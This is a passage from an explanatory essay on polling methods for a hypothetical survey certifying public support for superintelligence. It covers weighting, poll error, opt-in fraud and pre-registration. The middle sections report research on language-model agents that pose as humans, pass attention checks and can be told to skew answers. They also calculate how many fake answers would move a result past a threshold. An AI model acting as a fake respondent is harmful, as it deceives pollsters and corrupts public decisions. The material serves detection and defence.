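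### How weighting works

Some groups answer polls less often than others, whatever the method. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 200 of a poll's 2,000 respondents, or 10%. Analysts correct for this by dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the sample, which gives each young respondent a weight of 20/10 = 2 and everyone else a weight of 80/90, or about 0.89. If 75% of the young respondents and 50% of the others support building superintelligence, the raw result is 52.5% and the weighted result is 55%.

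The correction works only if the young people who answered resemble the young people who didn't. Suppose AI enthusiasts were more likely to reply, and true support among all adults under 30 was 60%. True national support would then be 52%, and weighting would have increased the overestimate from half a point to three points.

In practice, analysts weight on many characteristics at once, adjusting the weights repeatedly until the sample matches the population on each. When Pew Research Center compared six samples in 2021, it weighted on 12 variables, including race, education, religion, party, volunteering and how often people go online. Competent analysts can disagree about which variables to include, and this is a reason to choose them before anyone sees the data.

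Weighting also reduces precision, because some people's answers count for more than others'. In 2016 a tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* gave one 19-year-old man in Illinois about 30 times the average weight. The *New York Times* journalist Nate Cohn showed that this man's support for Donald Trump could move the national margin by about a point.

The design effect measures this loss of precision. For weights *w* in a sample of *n* people, it is *n* × Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)², and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. In the example with young adults, the design effect is 1.11, so the 2,000 respondents give an effective sample size of about 1,800. Surveys that send interviewers to several homes in one neighbourhood, as Eurobarometer does, lose further precision because neighbours tend to be alike.

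With a design effect of *d*, the 95% margin of error becomes 1.96 × √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A poll of 2,000 people with 60% support and a design effect of 1.5 has an effective sample of 2,000/1.5, or about 1,333. The standard error, the typical size of the error from chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,333), or about 1.3 points, so the margin is 2.6 points. A pollster who ignored the weights would report 2.1 points.

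### How wrong election polls have been

Even this wider margin accounts only for chance. To find out how much the other sources of error add, researchers need many polls that can be checked against the right answer, as election polls can.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The polls all came from the last three weeks of the races, and the comparison uses the Republican share of the two-party vote. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most stated margins of error imply.

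| Office | Typical error expected from chance | Actual typical error | Share of 95% ranges that contained the result | Average bias shared by polls of one race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President, by state | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

Part of the excess comes from pollsters leaving out the design effect. For some leading polls, weighting alone should widen the standard error by 30%, a design effect of about 1.7.

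To separate the rest, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which each poll's result is the true vote share, plus a bias common to all polls of that race, plus scatter. The scatter has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *τ*², where *τ*² is the variation beyond simple random sampling. In the Senate and governors' races, the shared bias was about as large as the error from chance. Its direction varies from race to race, and the polls favoured neither party overall, so nobody can subtract it in advance. Averaging more polls of the same race doesn't reduce it.

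Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because they miss the same hard-to-reach people, predict turnout in similar ways and correct for refusals with similar methods. Supporters of a losing candidate also become less willing to answer, which skews results even after weighting. Average response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, but the bias didn't grow noticeably, perhaps because weighting corrected most of the resulting error.

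These results give a rough estimate of the error in a poll on superintelligence. If a typical error is 3.5 points and chance alone would produce about 2.0, all other sources together would produce √(3.5² − 2.0²), or about 2.9 points. A larger sample reduces only the error from chance. With 2,000 people and 60% support, that error is 1.1 points before weighting, so the total is √(1.1² + 2.9²), or about 3.1 points. The 95% range is then about 6 points either way, from 54% to 66%, and a decision rule would have to allow for it.

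The figure could be too high for surveys about superintelligence, because a survey of all adults doesn't have to predict who will vote, and that prediction is probably a large source of error in election polls. It could also be too low, because many people have never thought about superintelligence, while voters know the candidates' names and have a real choice to make. The wording effects described earlier, some larger than 10 points, hardly arise when people are asked whether they will vote for Trump.

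### No result to check against

Researchers can't check a poll on superintelligence against a vote count, as they can with an election poll. If the prohibition ended and a company built superintelligence, people might learn whether it was safe, but not whether 60% or 52% of the public had wanted it. Even a referendum would be an imperfect check, because it would count only those who voted, after a campaign that had changed some minds. A government willing to hold a referendum would also have little need for the poll.

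A constant bias does little harm to a tracking poll, because it cancels out when analysts compare waves, but it remains in the level of support that a certifier compares with the threshold.

The best available substitute for checking a survey against a full count is to ask its respondents other questions for which population figures are on record. Pew did this in June and July 2021 with 29,937 adults in six online samples of about 5,000 each. Three samples came from panels that recruited their members by post and three from opt-in sources. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared their results with 28 benchmarks from official records and large government surveys, on subjects such as voting, health, work and family.

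The average error was 2.6 points for the three panels recruited by post (range 2.3 to 3.0) and 5.8 points for the opt-in samples (range 5.0 to 6.4). For adults under 30, the average error was 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the postal panels, and the gap was nearly the same for Hispanic adults.

Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who clicked "Yes" to almost anything. Pew Research Center asked everyone 16 yes-or-no questions. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults and 15% of those under 30 said yes to at least ten, compared with 1% to 2% on the postal panels. In another Pew experiment, in February 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share is close to zero. Some of these respondents may not have been young, since people who want the reward have reason to claim whatever age or ethnicity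 gets them past the screening questions.

Opt-in polls have already misled the public. In December 2023, one found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) re-examined that result, and UnHerd reported that Pew found about 3% in its own panel. The problem also affects polling on more common views. WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, described an opt-in poll in which 48% of young adults wanted abortion to be illegal or legal only in special circumstances. On the same subject, Pew found 26% and AP-NORC found 27%.

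A support question with the answers "Yes" and "No" would be very vulnerable to respondents who always say yes. If true support were 50% and 8% of the sample always said yes, the poll would show 0.92 × 50 + 8, or 54%. Weighting can't remove those four points. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that statistical methods for making opt-in samples more representative assume that the answers are accurate.

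Panels recruited by post include too many people who take part in civic life, because those people are also more likely to answer letters from pollsters. All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points, even after weighting for volunteering and voter registration, whereas two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. If civically active people think differently about superintelligence from other people, estimates of support would be biased even if the panels matched official figures on smoking or marriage.

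### Westwood's artificial respondent

Pollsters have long used attention checks to remove careless respondents and simple bots. The checks are questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether a program based on a language model could pass them. The paper won the Cozzarelli Prize from PNAS, the journal that published it (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026).

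Westwood tested the program on 20 checks from the research literature, running each check 300 times and having the program pose as a different American every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon. It declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for AI but that almost no person can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. It always gave the human answer when asked directly whether it was human.

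Instructions could also bias the program's answers. When Westwood told it to favour one party, the share of its answers supporting the Republican candidate in 2028 moved from 38% to 97% or 1%, depending on the instruction. The program still reported a plausible mix of party loyalties, so an analyst who checked only the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would not have noticed the bias.

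He then calculated how many such answers would have changed the results of seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. It would have taken between 10 and 52 false answers to change which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Averaging polls offered limited protection. In a simulation of ten polls of 1,500 people, fewer than 30 false answers in each of five polls were enough to turn a narrow lead into an apparent tie.

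The same arithmetic gives the number of false "yes" answers needed to reach a threshold. If true support is *s*, the threshold is *t* and *n* real people answer, that number is *n*(*t* − *s*)/(1 − *t*). With 2,000 people and a threshold of 60%, it is 100 if true support is 58% and 50 if it is 59%. Opponents would need fewer false answers to lower the result by the same amount, because at a threshold of 60% each added "no" moves the result further than each added "yes". About 67 would bring 62% down to 60%.

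Westwood shows what artificial respondents can do but doesn't claim that they dominate online panels. To save time, he generated the answers without going through the survey website, so the trials tested the quality of the answers but not whether a panel company would have noticed the program behind them.

### Replies from survey researchers

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), self-published after PNAS rejected it, mainly criticizes that gap. It argues that Westwood treated three different cases as one: a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a program that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and a program that stays active in a panel for months without human help. According to the paper, only the third could corrupt polls on a large scale, and Westwood never tested it. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account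 over time, check the device behind it and look for unusual patterns across surveys.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how respondents are chosen. Suppose a panel has 100,000 active members and picks respondents at random. To get 100 false answers into a survey alongside 2,000 real ones, an attacker would need about 5,000 accounts, each with a believable history. A marketplace where members choose their own surveys is much easier to attack, because the attacker could send every account to the same survey.

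The critics disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They also object that Westwood withheld part of his code, so nobody can fully repeat his tests. Westwood has made the same complaint about Prolific.

### How many answers are false

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, made the first large count of AI agents, meaning programs that complete a survey by themselves. Prolific paid for the study, and the lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for the company. The study covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. AI agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts. Chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people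 on nearly every measure.

Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood told the site that he had declined to join the study and that outsiders can't check its claims because Prolific hasn't let them use the tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings on their platforms, who may be more reliable than the average member.

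Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), an independent team, found higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, several kinds of AI agent and members of seven platforms. Some commonly used tests were no use because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. Five tests worked well, and the researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of those as possibly AI.

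| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one effective test |
|---|---|---|
| People observed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch with Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and Prolific's failure rate isn't clearly different from the rate among people observed in person. Some of the online failures were presumably by humans, since people at home paste text and look things up. The failure rates are therefore closer to an upper estimate of the share of AI agents, unless some agents passed the tests. They still matter for polls about AI. Verasight's survey, in which 67% favoured a pause, used one of the better platforms, but nearly one in five respondents on Qualtrics's panel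 failed.

The suspect answers also changed a result. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to let AI complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was well above the average among people observed in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspect answers.

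The tests flagged every agent that ran by itself on general instructions, and all six that outside experts had designed without seeing the survey. They never detected the agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. The researchers conclude that such agents are too slow and expensive to earn money. Their argument works well for fraud committed for profit but poorly for surveys about superintelligence, where a company or campaign might gladly spend $623 on 100 answers.

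Agents used only to collect the dollar could also distort the result. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) remark in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can answer questions about shampoo fluently without ever having used any. An agent that reaches the support question has to choose an answer, and that answer would come from a model trained by an AI company, quite possibly a company that hopes to build superintelligence.

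Real people who use AI to help them answer are more common than AI agents. Westwood reports that 34% of a 2024 Prolific sample admitted using AI on open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that explicit instructions not to use language models had less impact than other factors, and recommends recording keystrokes to detect such use. The support question is fairly safe, because few people would ask a chatbot which of four boxes to tick. But to follow changes in what "superintelligence" means to people, the organisers would also need an open question about what the word brings to mind, and that question would be vulnerable to AI-written answers.

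Survey fraud by people is also widespread. Leib Litman of CloudResearch found social media groups that trade advice on getting into paid surveys. He also showed, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports, that much of what looks like bot traffic comes from people in other countries who know little English. Their answers to a national poll are as false as those a bot generates.

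### What each defence costs

Detection tests are the cheapest defence but the least lasting. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software for recognising AI-written text did little better than guessing against agents that imitated a whole person. Behavioural signs were more useful, but the agents' designers can learn to hide each one. The tests also have to stay secret to work, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the questionnaire in advance. The organisers could lodge the tests with a third party until the interviews are over. Harder tests would also shut out some real people, especially those with less education or weaker English.

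The other defences make it harder for a false respondent to enter the sample in the first place.

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by post | Letters and incentives for many households that never reply, and weeks of waiting | People who ignore letters, and panel members who let AI answer later surveys |
| Identity checks | Little money per person, but a loss of privacy | Who answers after the check, and who refuses to take it |
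| In-person interviews | Highest cost per answer, and months of work | Refusals, embarrassment in front of an interviewer, and interviewers who invent answers |
| Parallel samples from separate firms | The price of a whole survey for each extra firm | Biases that the firms share, and small amounts of fraud |

Recruitment by post gives the most protection for the money. An attacker can't volunteer and has to wait for a letter. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so someone who controlled 1,000 addresses would have less than one chance in ten of receiving even one of 10,000 invitations. Westwood considers samples drawn from addresses or random phone numbers "likely" immune. The protection is weaker for a standing panel, because members could hand over their logins years after the letter arrived. For a deciding survey, the organisers should therefore write to a new sample of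 addresses.

In an identity check, a panel company compares a member's details with official documents or other records. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes checks of phone numbers, public records and location, though the company is advertising its own product. Westwood told Dartmouth that the technology to verify human participation exists and only the will to use it is missing. His paper is more cautious, because a person can prove their identity and then let a program answer. In surveys about superintelligence, people who distrust AI companies may also be the least willing to scan their faces for a survey firm, and losing them would raise measured support.

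In-person interviews nearly rule out an artificial respondent, because an interviewer sees who is answering. They are very expensive. The federal award for the 2026 General Social Survey comes to about $2,400 per interview if the sample is the same size as in 2024, though the interviews are long and the award also pays for design and data work. In-person interviews don't guarantee a good sample either, as Eurobarometer's response rate of 14% in Finland shows. Interviewers sometimes invent interviews, and a chatbot could now help them do it convincingly, so supervisors have to call some households back to check. Gordon told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person interviews alone would be "extremely regressive", because he thinks such samples are usually less diverse. He works for an online platform, but his objection holds for any in-person survey confined to a few convenient places.

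If separate firms ask the same question in the same week, an attacker has to enter several samples instead of one, and a large gap between the firms' results would be a warning. A small gap would not show whether answers had been faked. With 2,000 respondents each, 60% support and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between two firms is about 3.7 points, so the 100 false answers that turn 58% into 60% would probably go unnoticed. The firms also have to recruit their respondents separately. One of the opt-in samples in Pew's comparison drew about two fifths of its respondents from three marketplaces, and two pollsters who buy from the same marketplace may be interviewing the same people or the same programs.

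For the deciding survey, it would be sensible to have two firms each recruit by post from fresh addresses and send interviewers to a random sample of the households that don't reply. The visits would show whether people who ignore letters think differently about superintelligence, which identity checks or a larger online sample couldn't show. Opt-in polls could still test wordings and follow the trend between deciding surveys. For those uses, saving a few dollars per answer matters, and 100 false answers would do far less harm than in the deciding survey.

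## What a pre-registered protocol would fix in advance

Even when two firms have interviewed real people from well-drawn samples, analysts still have to turn the answers into one percentage by choosing weights and deciding which interviews to discard and how to treat people who have no opinion. If they make these choices after seeing the answers, they can sometimes move a result past a threshold without falsifying anything. Pre-registration prevents this if the organisers publish all of these choices before the first interview and then keep to them.

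### From clinical trials to social science

Medical researchers adopted pre-registration first. Two public registries of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors began to require that a trial be registered before it started if it was to be considered for publication. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) gives this history and notes that the Declaration of Helsinki, a code of ethics for medical research, now requires registration before researchers recruit the first participant.

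Social scientists followed about a decade later. The American Economic Association opened a registry in 2013, and many researchers began writing pre-analysis plans, which set out in detail how they would analyse their data. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of papers with a pre-registered experiment in 19 economics journals rose from seven in 2017 to more than 170 in 2023.

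Registration addresses two problems. The first is that researchers can choose an analysis after seeing the results. *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (Olken, 2015) cites a demonstration by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel that researchers with opposite agendas could have drawn opposite, coherent stories from one study by picking only the positive or only the negative significant results. The second is the "file drawer problem", in which researchers or journals leave unwelcome results unpublished.

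A company that commissions polls could mislead the public without altering any data, by publishing only the favorable ones. Suppose 57% of the public supports building superintelligence, the threshold is 60%, and each poll is a simple random sample of 1,000 people. One poll has about a 3% chance of reaching 60%, but 20 polls have about a 43% chance of producing at least one that does. If the company publishes only that one, outsiders see a properly conducted poll. A registry would reveal the other 19 if the company had to register every poll and somebody looked. *Pre-Analysis Plans* (Ofosu and Posner, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who might use such plans, in which only 38% said they had ever searched a registry for studies that others had started on a topic.

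Pollsters may also adjust an unusual result until it resembles other polls, a practice known as herding. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, the political scientists Josh Clinton and John Lapinski warned that suspiciously many polls showed the same margins, when chance alone should have produced more variety (reported in Political Wire's *There should be a broader range of poll results*, 2024).

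### One Florida poll, five results

In September 2016 Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* sent the raw data from a Florida poll of 867 people to four outside teams and asked each to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. The statistician Andrew Gelman, a member of one team, listed the results in a blog post, *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016).

| Who analysed the data | Estimate |
|---|---|
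| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Charles Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Patrick Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| *New York Times* and Siena College, the original pollsters | Clinton +1 |
| Sam Corbett-Davies, David Rothschild and Gelman | Trump +1 |

The respondents and their answers were identical, so neither wording nor chance in drawing the sample can explain the differences. Gelman attributes his team's result mainly to party registration. The sample contained a larger share of registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters, so it gave them less weight. Cohn says pollsters must also decide who is likely to vote and which demographic mix the sample should match, and that these decisions can make a huge difference.

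Gelman thinks the spread is smaller than it looks. When one point of support moves from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by two points, so a 5-point range in the lead is a range of about 2.5 points in a candidate's share. A certifier would compare a share with a threshold, so the 2.5-point range is the relevant one. A difference of that size could still move a result from 58% to above 60%.

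Trump won Florida by 1.19 points, according to *Accuracy of 2016 Polls* (2016). This doesn't prove that Gelman's team made the best choices, because voters had several weeks after the poll to change their minds. Gelman (2016) wrote after the election that he hadn't taken the estimate too seriously because it came from just one poll.

Josh Clinton showed that a single analyst could produce an even wider range. He took a national survey of 1,924 registered voters from October 2024, dropped those who were unsure or had missing demographic data, and weighted the remaining 1,718 in several ways. *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (Clinton, 2024) gives Kamala Harris's lead under each weighting.

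| Weighting | Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points |
| Demographics of 2020 voters | 9.0 points |
| The same, plus Pew's figures for party identification | 3.9 points |
| The same demographics, plus Gallup's figures for party identification | 0.9 points |
| The same demographics, plus 2020 vote, assuming 5% new voters | 5.2 points |
| The same demographics, plus 2020 vote, assuming 15% new voters | 6.7 points |

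A pollster could defend any of the weighted results. Even a promise to "weight by party" would leave open which party-affiliation figures to use. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) reports that Gallup had Democrats 3 points ahead in party affiliation that August and Republicans 5 points ahead in September. The organisers would have to name the exact edition they planned to use.

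The choice could also matter in a survey about superintelligence. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats supported building it. Using the September figures instead of the August ones would move about 4% of the weighted sample from Democrats to Republicans, which would raise national support by 0.04 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 0.8 points. This effect is small, but it adds to those of other choices. Four decisions with two defensible options each would give an analyst 16 results to pick from.

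### The protocol, item by item

Ofosu and Posner use Olken's test of whether a plan is specific enough. Two programmers given the plan should be able to prepare the data without asking questions, and both should get the same answer. A plan that passed this test would have made the five Florida results agree, though not necessarily on the right number.

The example entries below are for an imaginary American survey in 2030, when the prohibition is in force and the scientific condition has been met. They follow the design described earlier, with two firms and two support questions. The figures are illustrative.

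| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question text and order | Full text in English and Spanish. The question on the prohibition comes first, then the one on building, then whether such AI already exists. No other questions about AI precede them. |
| Definitions shown | "AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks". Interviewers may repeat this but not explain it. A random three quarters of respondents first read one sentence on the scientists' finding. |
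| Population | Everyone aged 18 or over living in a US household, citizen or not |
| Sampling frame | The Postal Service's address list as of 1 February 2030, with one randomly chosen adult per household |
| Mode | Web or paper, with visits to a random tenth of households that don't reply |
| Sample size | 15,000 addresses per firm, with about 3,000 interviews expected. Neither firm may add addresses later. |
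| Field dates | 1 March to 10 May 2030 |
| Weighting variables | Age, sex, race, education, region and party, with the source and edition of each population figure. No weight may exceed five times the average. |
| "Don't know" | Counts in the total, as does a skipped answer. Someone who breaks off before the support question counts as not having taken part. |
| Exclusions | Duplicates, failed identity checks, and web interviews shorter than a third of the median time |
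| Main estimate | Weighted share, on each question, of everyone who saw the scientific sentence, with the two firms' samples combined |
| Decision rule | Met only if the lower end of the 95% range is at least 60% on both questions |
| Publication date | Noon on 1 July 2030, whatever the result |
| Data release | Anonymised answers, weights and computer code at the same moment |
| Failed fieldwork | If either firm has fewer than 2,400 interviews by 10 May, both continue for 21 days. If that isn't enough, they void the survey and start a new one within six months. |

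The organisers should also name everyone who pays for the survey. Ofosu and Posner note that a plan can protect researchers from funders who have a stake in the result, because both sides agree beforehand on what the researchers will report. A polling firm working for an AI company would have particular reason to want this protection.

Fixing the sample size and the dates keeps a firm from watching the running total and stopping when the result looks favorable. The protocol should also fix the rules for excluding respondents, since exclusions can change the result. If 2,400 of 4,000 respondents say yes, support is 60%. If an analyst then removes 200 hasty respondents, 160 of whom said yes, support falls to 59%. Removing hasty respondents may be right, but the analyst should have to decide that before seeing their answers.

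The organisers can write the analysis program before fieldwork, test it on invented data and register it with the protocol. The code can settle details that prose leaves vague. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), whose plan was public before its main work began, has a script that calculates an interval and prints which of the planned outcomes applies. A certifier could use a similar program to print "met" or "not met".

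### How "don't know" can decide the result

Suppose 55% of respondents support building superintelligence, 30% oppose it and 15% don't know. Support is 55% of all respondents but 55/(55 + 30), or about 65%, of those with an opinion. Support would therefore meet a 60% threshold only if the "don't know" answers were excluded.

| Treatment of the 15% | Support | Compared with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in the total | 55% | Below |
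| Leave them out | 65% | Above |
| Divide them evenly between the two sides | 62.5% | Above |
| Ask which way they lean; 4 of the 15 points lean towards support | 59% | Below |

If a share *d* of respondents answer "don't know", leaving them out turns support of *s* into *s*/(1 − *d*). Reaching 60% then requires support from only 0.6 × (1 − *d*) of all respondents. With 15% undecided, that is 51%, so the exclusion lowers the threshold by 9 points. With 30% undecided, it is 42%, and a survey could be used to certify "strong public buy-in" when most respondents had not expressed support.

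The best argument for leaving undecided people out of the total is that elections leave out non-voters, who let others decide and aren't counted as opposing the winner. Including undecided people gives "don't know" the same effect as "oppose", which may misrepresent those who would be content either way.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires strong support before a change, and a person with no opinion hasn't given any. Counting everyone therefore fits its wording better than counting only people with opinions. It also fits the choice to put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. A government could instead count only people with opinions and compensate with a higher threshold, as long as it chose the two together, since the meaning of "60%" depends on who is counted.

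The protocol also has to fix how easily people can choose "don't know". People will usually give that answer more often when a web page displays it than when an interviewer accepts it only if they volunteer it. If one firm showed the option and the other hid it, their results could differ even with the same public and the same formula. In the 2024 example, Josh Clinton could drop unsure voters with little effect because they made up only 3.2% of the sample. Superintelligence is less familiar than the presidential candidates were, so the undecided share could easily be several times larger.

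### How well plans have worked

Ofosu and Posner checked whether 195 plans that political scientists and economists registered between 2011 and 2016 were precise enough to limit later choices. Just over half met all four main requirements: a clear hypothesis, a clearly defined main outcome, a clearly defined main explanatory variable, and an exact statistical model. About another third met three. The plans were much weaker on what researchers would do when something went wrong.

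| What the researchers had to specify | Share of plans that did | Counterpart in a support survey |
|---|---|---|
| A clear hypothesis | 90% | The claim that support reaches the threshold |
| The main outcome | 77% | The support question and which answers count as support |
| The exact statistical model | 68% | The weighting and the main estimate |
| Missing data or people dropping out | 25% | "Don't know", skipped answers and refusals |
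| Outliers | 8% | Limits on weights and exclusions |

The items that researchers most often left open are therefore close to the ones that could decide a certification.

Of the 195 projects, 93 had produced a public paper. In 61% of these papers, the researchers reported on every main hypothesis from their plan. In 14 papers they used a different statistical model from the one they had registered, and they mentioned the change in only one. In 18% of the papers they tested hypotheses that weren't in the plan, usually without saying so.

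These were early plans, and practice may have improved since, but newer studies still find large gaps between plans and papers. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports-science articles from 2024. Of the 134 pre-registered papers that stated a hypothesis, 69% had registered a different one or none. *Do Political Scientists Stick to Their Pre-Registration Plans?*, a 2026 conference paper by Plümper, found that researchers had added, omitted or substantially revised hypotheses in most of the pre-registered political science studies it sampled. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, or 28% of its sample, either followed their plan or disclosed every deviation.

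Medicine has the longest record of pre-registration, and its results are also mixed. The 2023 review combined earlier checks of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that the published main outcome differed in some way from the registered one in 29% to 37% of such studies. That range includes changes researchers may have disclosed, so it overstates concealment.

Detailed analysis plans seem to help. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. They looked for signs that researchers had steered results towards statistical significance or that journals had favoured significant results. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but they found less evidence of both problems where researchers had also registered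 an analysis plan. Researchers who write such plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Still, a certifier shouldn't accept a registry entry that contains only a title, a question and a sample size.

A certification should be easier to hold to its plan than most academic work. It has one main question, whereas nearly a third of the plans that Ofosu and Posner read listed more than 20 hypotheses. It would also have motivated critics, since companies and campaigners would surely check every line against the plan if billions of dollars depended on the result. Researchers rarely gain anything by comparing a colleague's paper with its plan. Of the experimental economists whom Imai and colleagues surveyed, 70% said they checked plans at least some of the time when reviewing a paper, so many papers presumably pass review without a check. *RegCheck* (2026)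 offers a software tool for making such comparisons.

### Approval beforehand and disclosure afterwards

Ordinary pre-registration doesn't require anyone to approve the plan, but a registered report does. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before collecting data, reviewers ask for changes, and the editors agree in principle to publish the study whatever it finds. This helps prevent both later changes to the analysis and the file drawer problem, in which studies go unpublished because of their results.

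*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports that parapsychology had an early version of this system long before mainstream psychology did, and that the resulting reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. This would be expected if journals had been screening out nonsignificant results, although researchers who accept early review may also differ from those who don't. Ofosu and Posner describe two other trials. The editors of a 2016 special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, while a pilot at the *Journal of Development Economics* went better.

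A registered report suits a certification well because survey researchers could review the protocol before fieldwork and object to slanted questions while there was still time to change them. Supporters and opponents of superintelligence could each nominate some of the reviewers. Once the reviewers approved the protocol, neither side could easily claim that the other had designed the test alone. Review takes time, as does writing the plan. A quarter of the researchers in Ofosu and Posner's survey spent more than a month on a plan, and about eight in ten of those surveyed said that writing one had led them to improve their design or analysis.

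American pollsters already have disclosure rules, but these take effect only when researchers release results. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised in June, covers what researchers must reveal, and AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists the twelve items they must reveal at once. These items include the sponsor, the exact wording, any preceding text that might influence answers, the source of the sample, the dates, the weighting and the checks on data quality. Researchers must provide further details, such as how they manage a panel, within 30 days of a request.

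Under the new rules, only human beings count as participants, and researchers may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey." If they mix AI-generated answers with human ones, they have to say so.

These rules would make a support survey much easier to judge, and the organisers could use the twelve items as a checklist for the protocol. But a pollster could weight the data in ten ways and publish only the most favourable result, with a full description of that method. The code forbids knowingly choosing methods that give misleading conclusions, but outsiders would struggle to prove a breach because they wouldn't see the other nine results. The rules don't require a threshold or a decision rule. They also allow researchers to withhold the dataset for up to a year, which is too long if a prohibition could end in the meantime. AAPOR states that it doesn't certify anyone's competence, so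 a firm's membership can't replace a review of the protocol.

### Bad questions and sudden events

Registering a survey question doesn't improve it. If Data for Progress had pre-registered its combined question on pausing AI and banning superintelligence, the 68% in favour would be just as hard to interpret. In their survey, Imai and colleagues found that researchers tend to consider registered results more credible, so registration might even make the results of a bad question more persuasive. The organisers therefore have to test the question in interviews and split-ballot experiments before they register it, and they should publish the results of those tests with the protocol.

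Events after registration can also undermine a good question. A serious accident could happen halfway through the interviews, or a president could give "superintelligence" a new meaning before fieldwork begins, as Trump did with the name for AI in general. If the meaning changed, following the plan strictly would produce a precise answer to a question that people no longer understood as intended.

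Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow in such cases. Most of the researchers Imai and colleagues surveyed would allow unlimited deviations from a plan if every change is documented and explained. The *American Journal of Political Science* has a similar policy. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plans (PAP) Policy Change*, announced that authors must clearly note differences from a plan in the main text or footnotes, but still need not follow the plan strictly. Bennett and colleagues did much the same in their own study. They had planned to compare four groups of journals, but the lowest group had too few articles, so they merged it with the next one and also published the original comparison.

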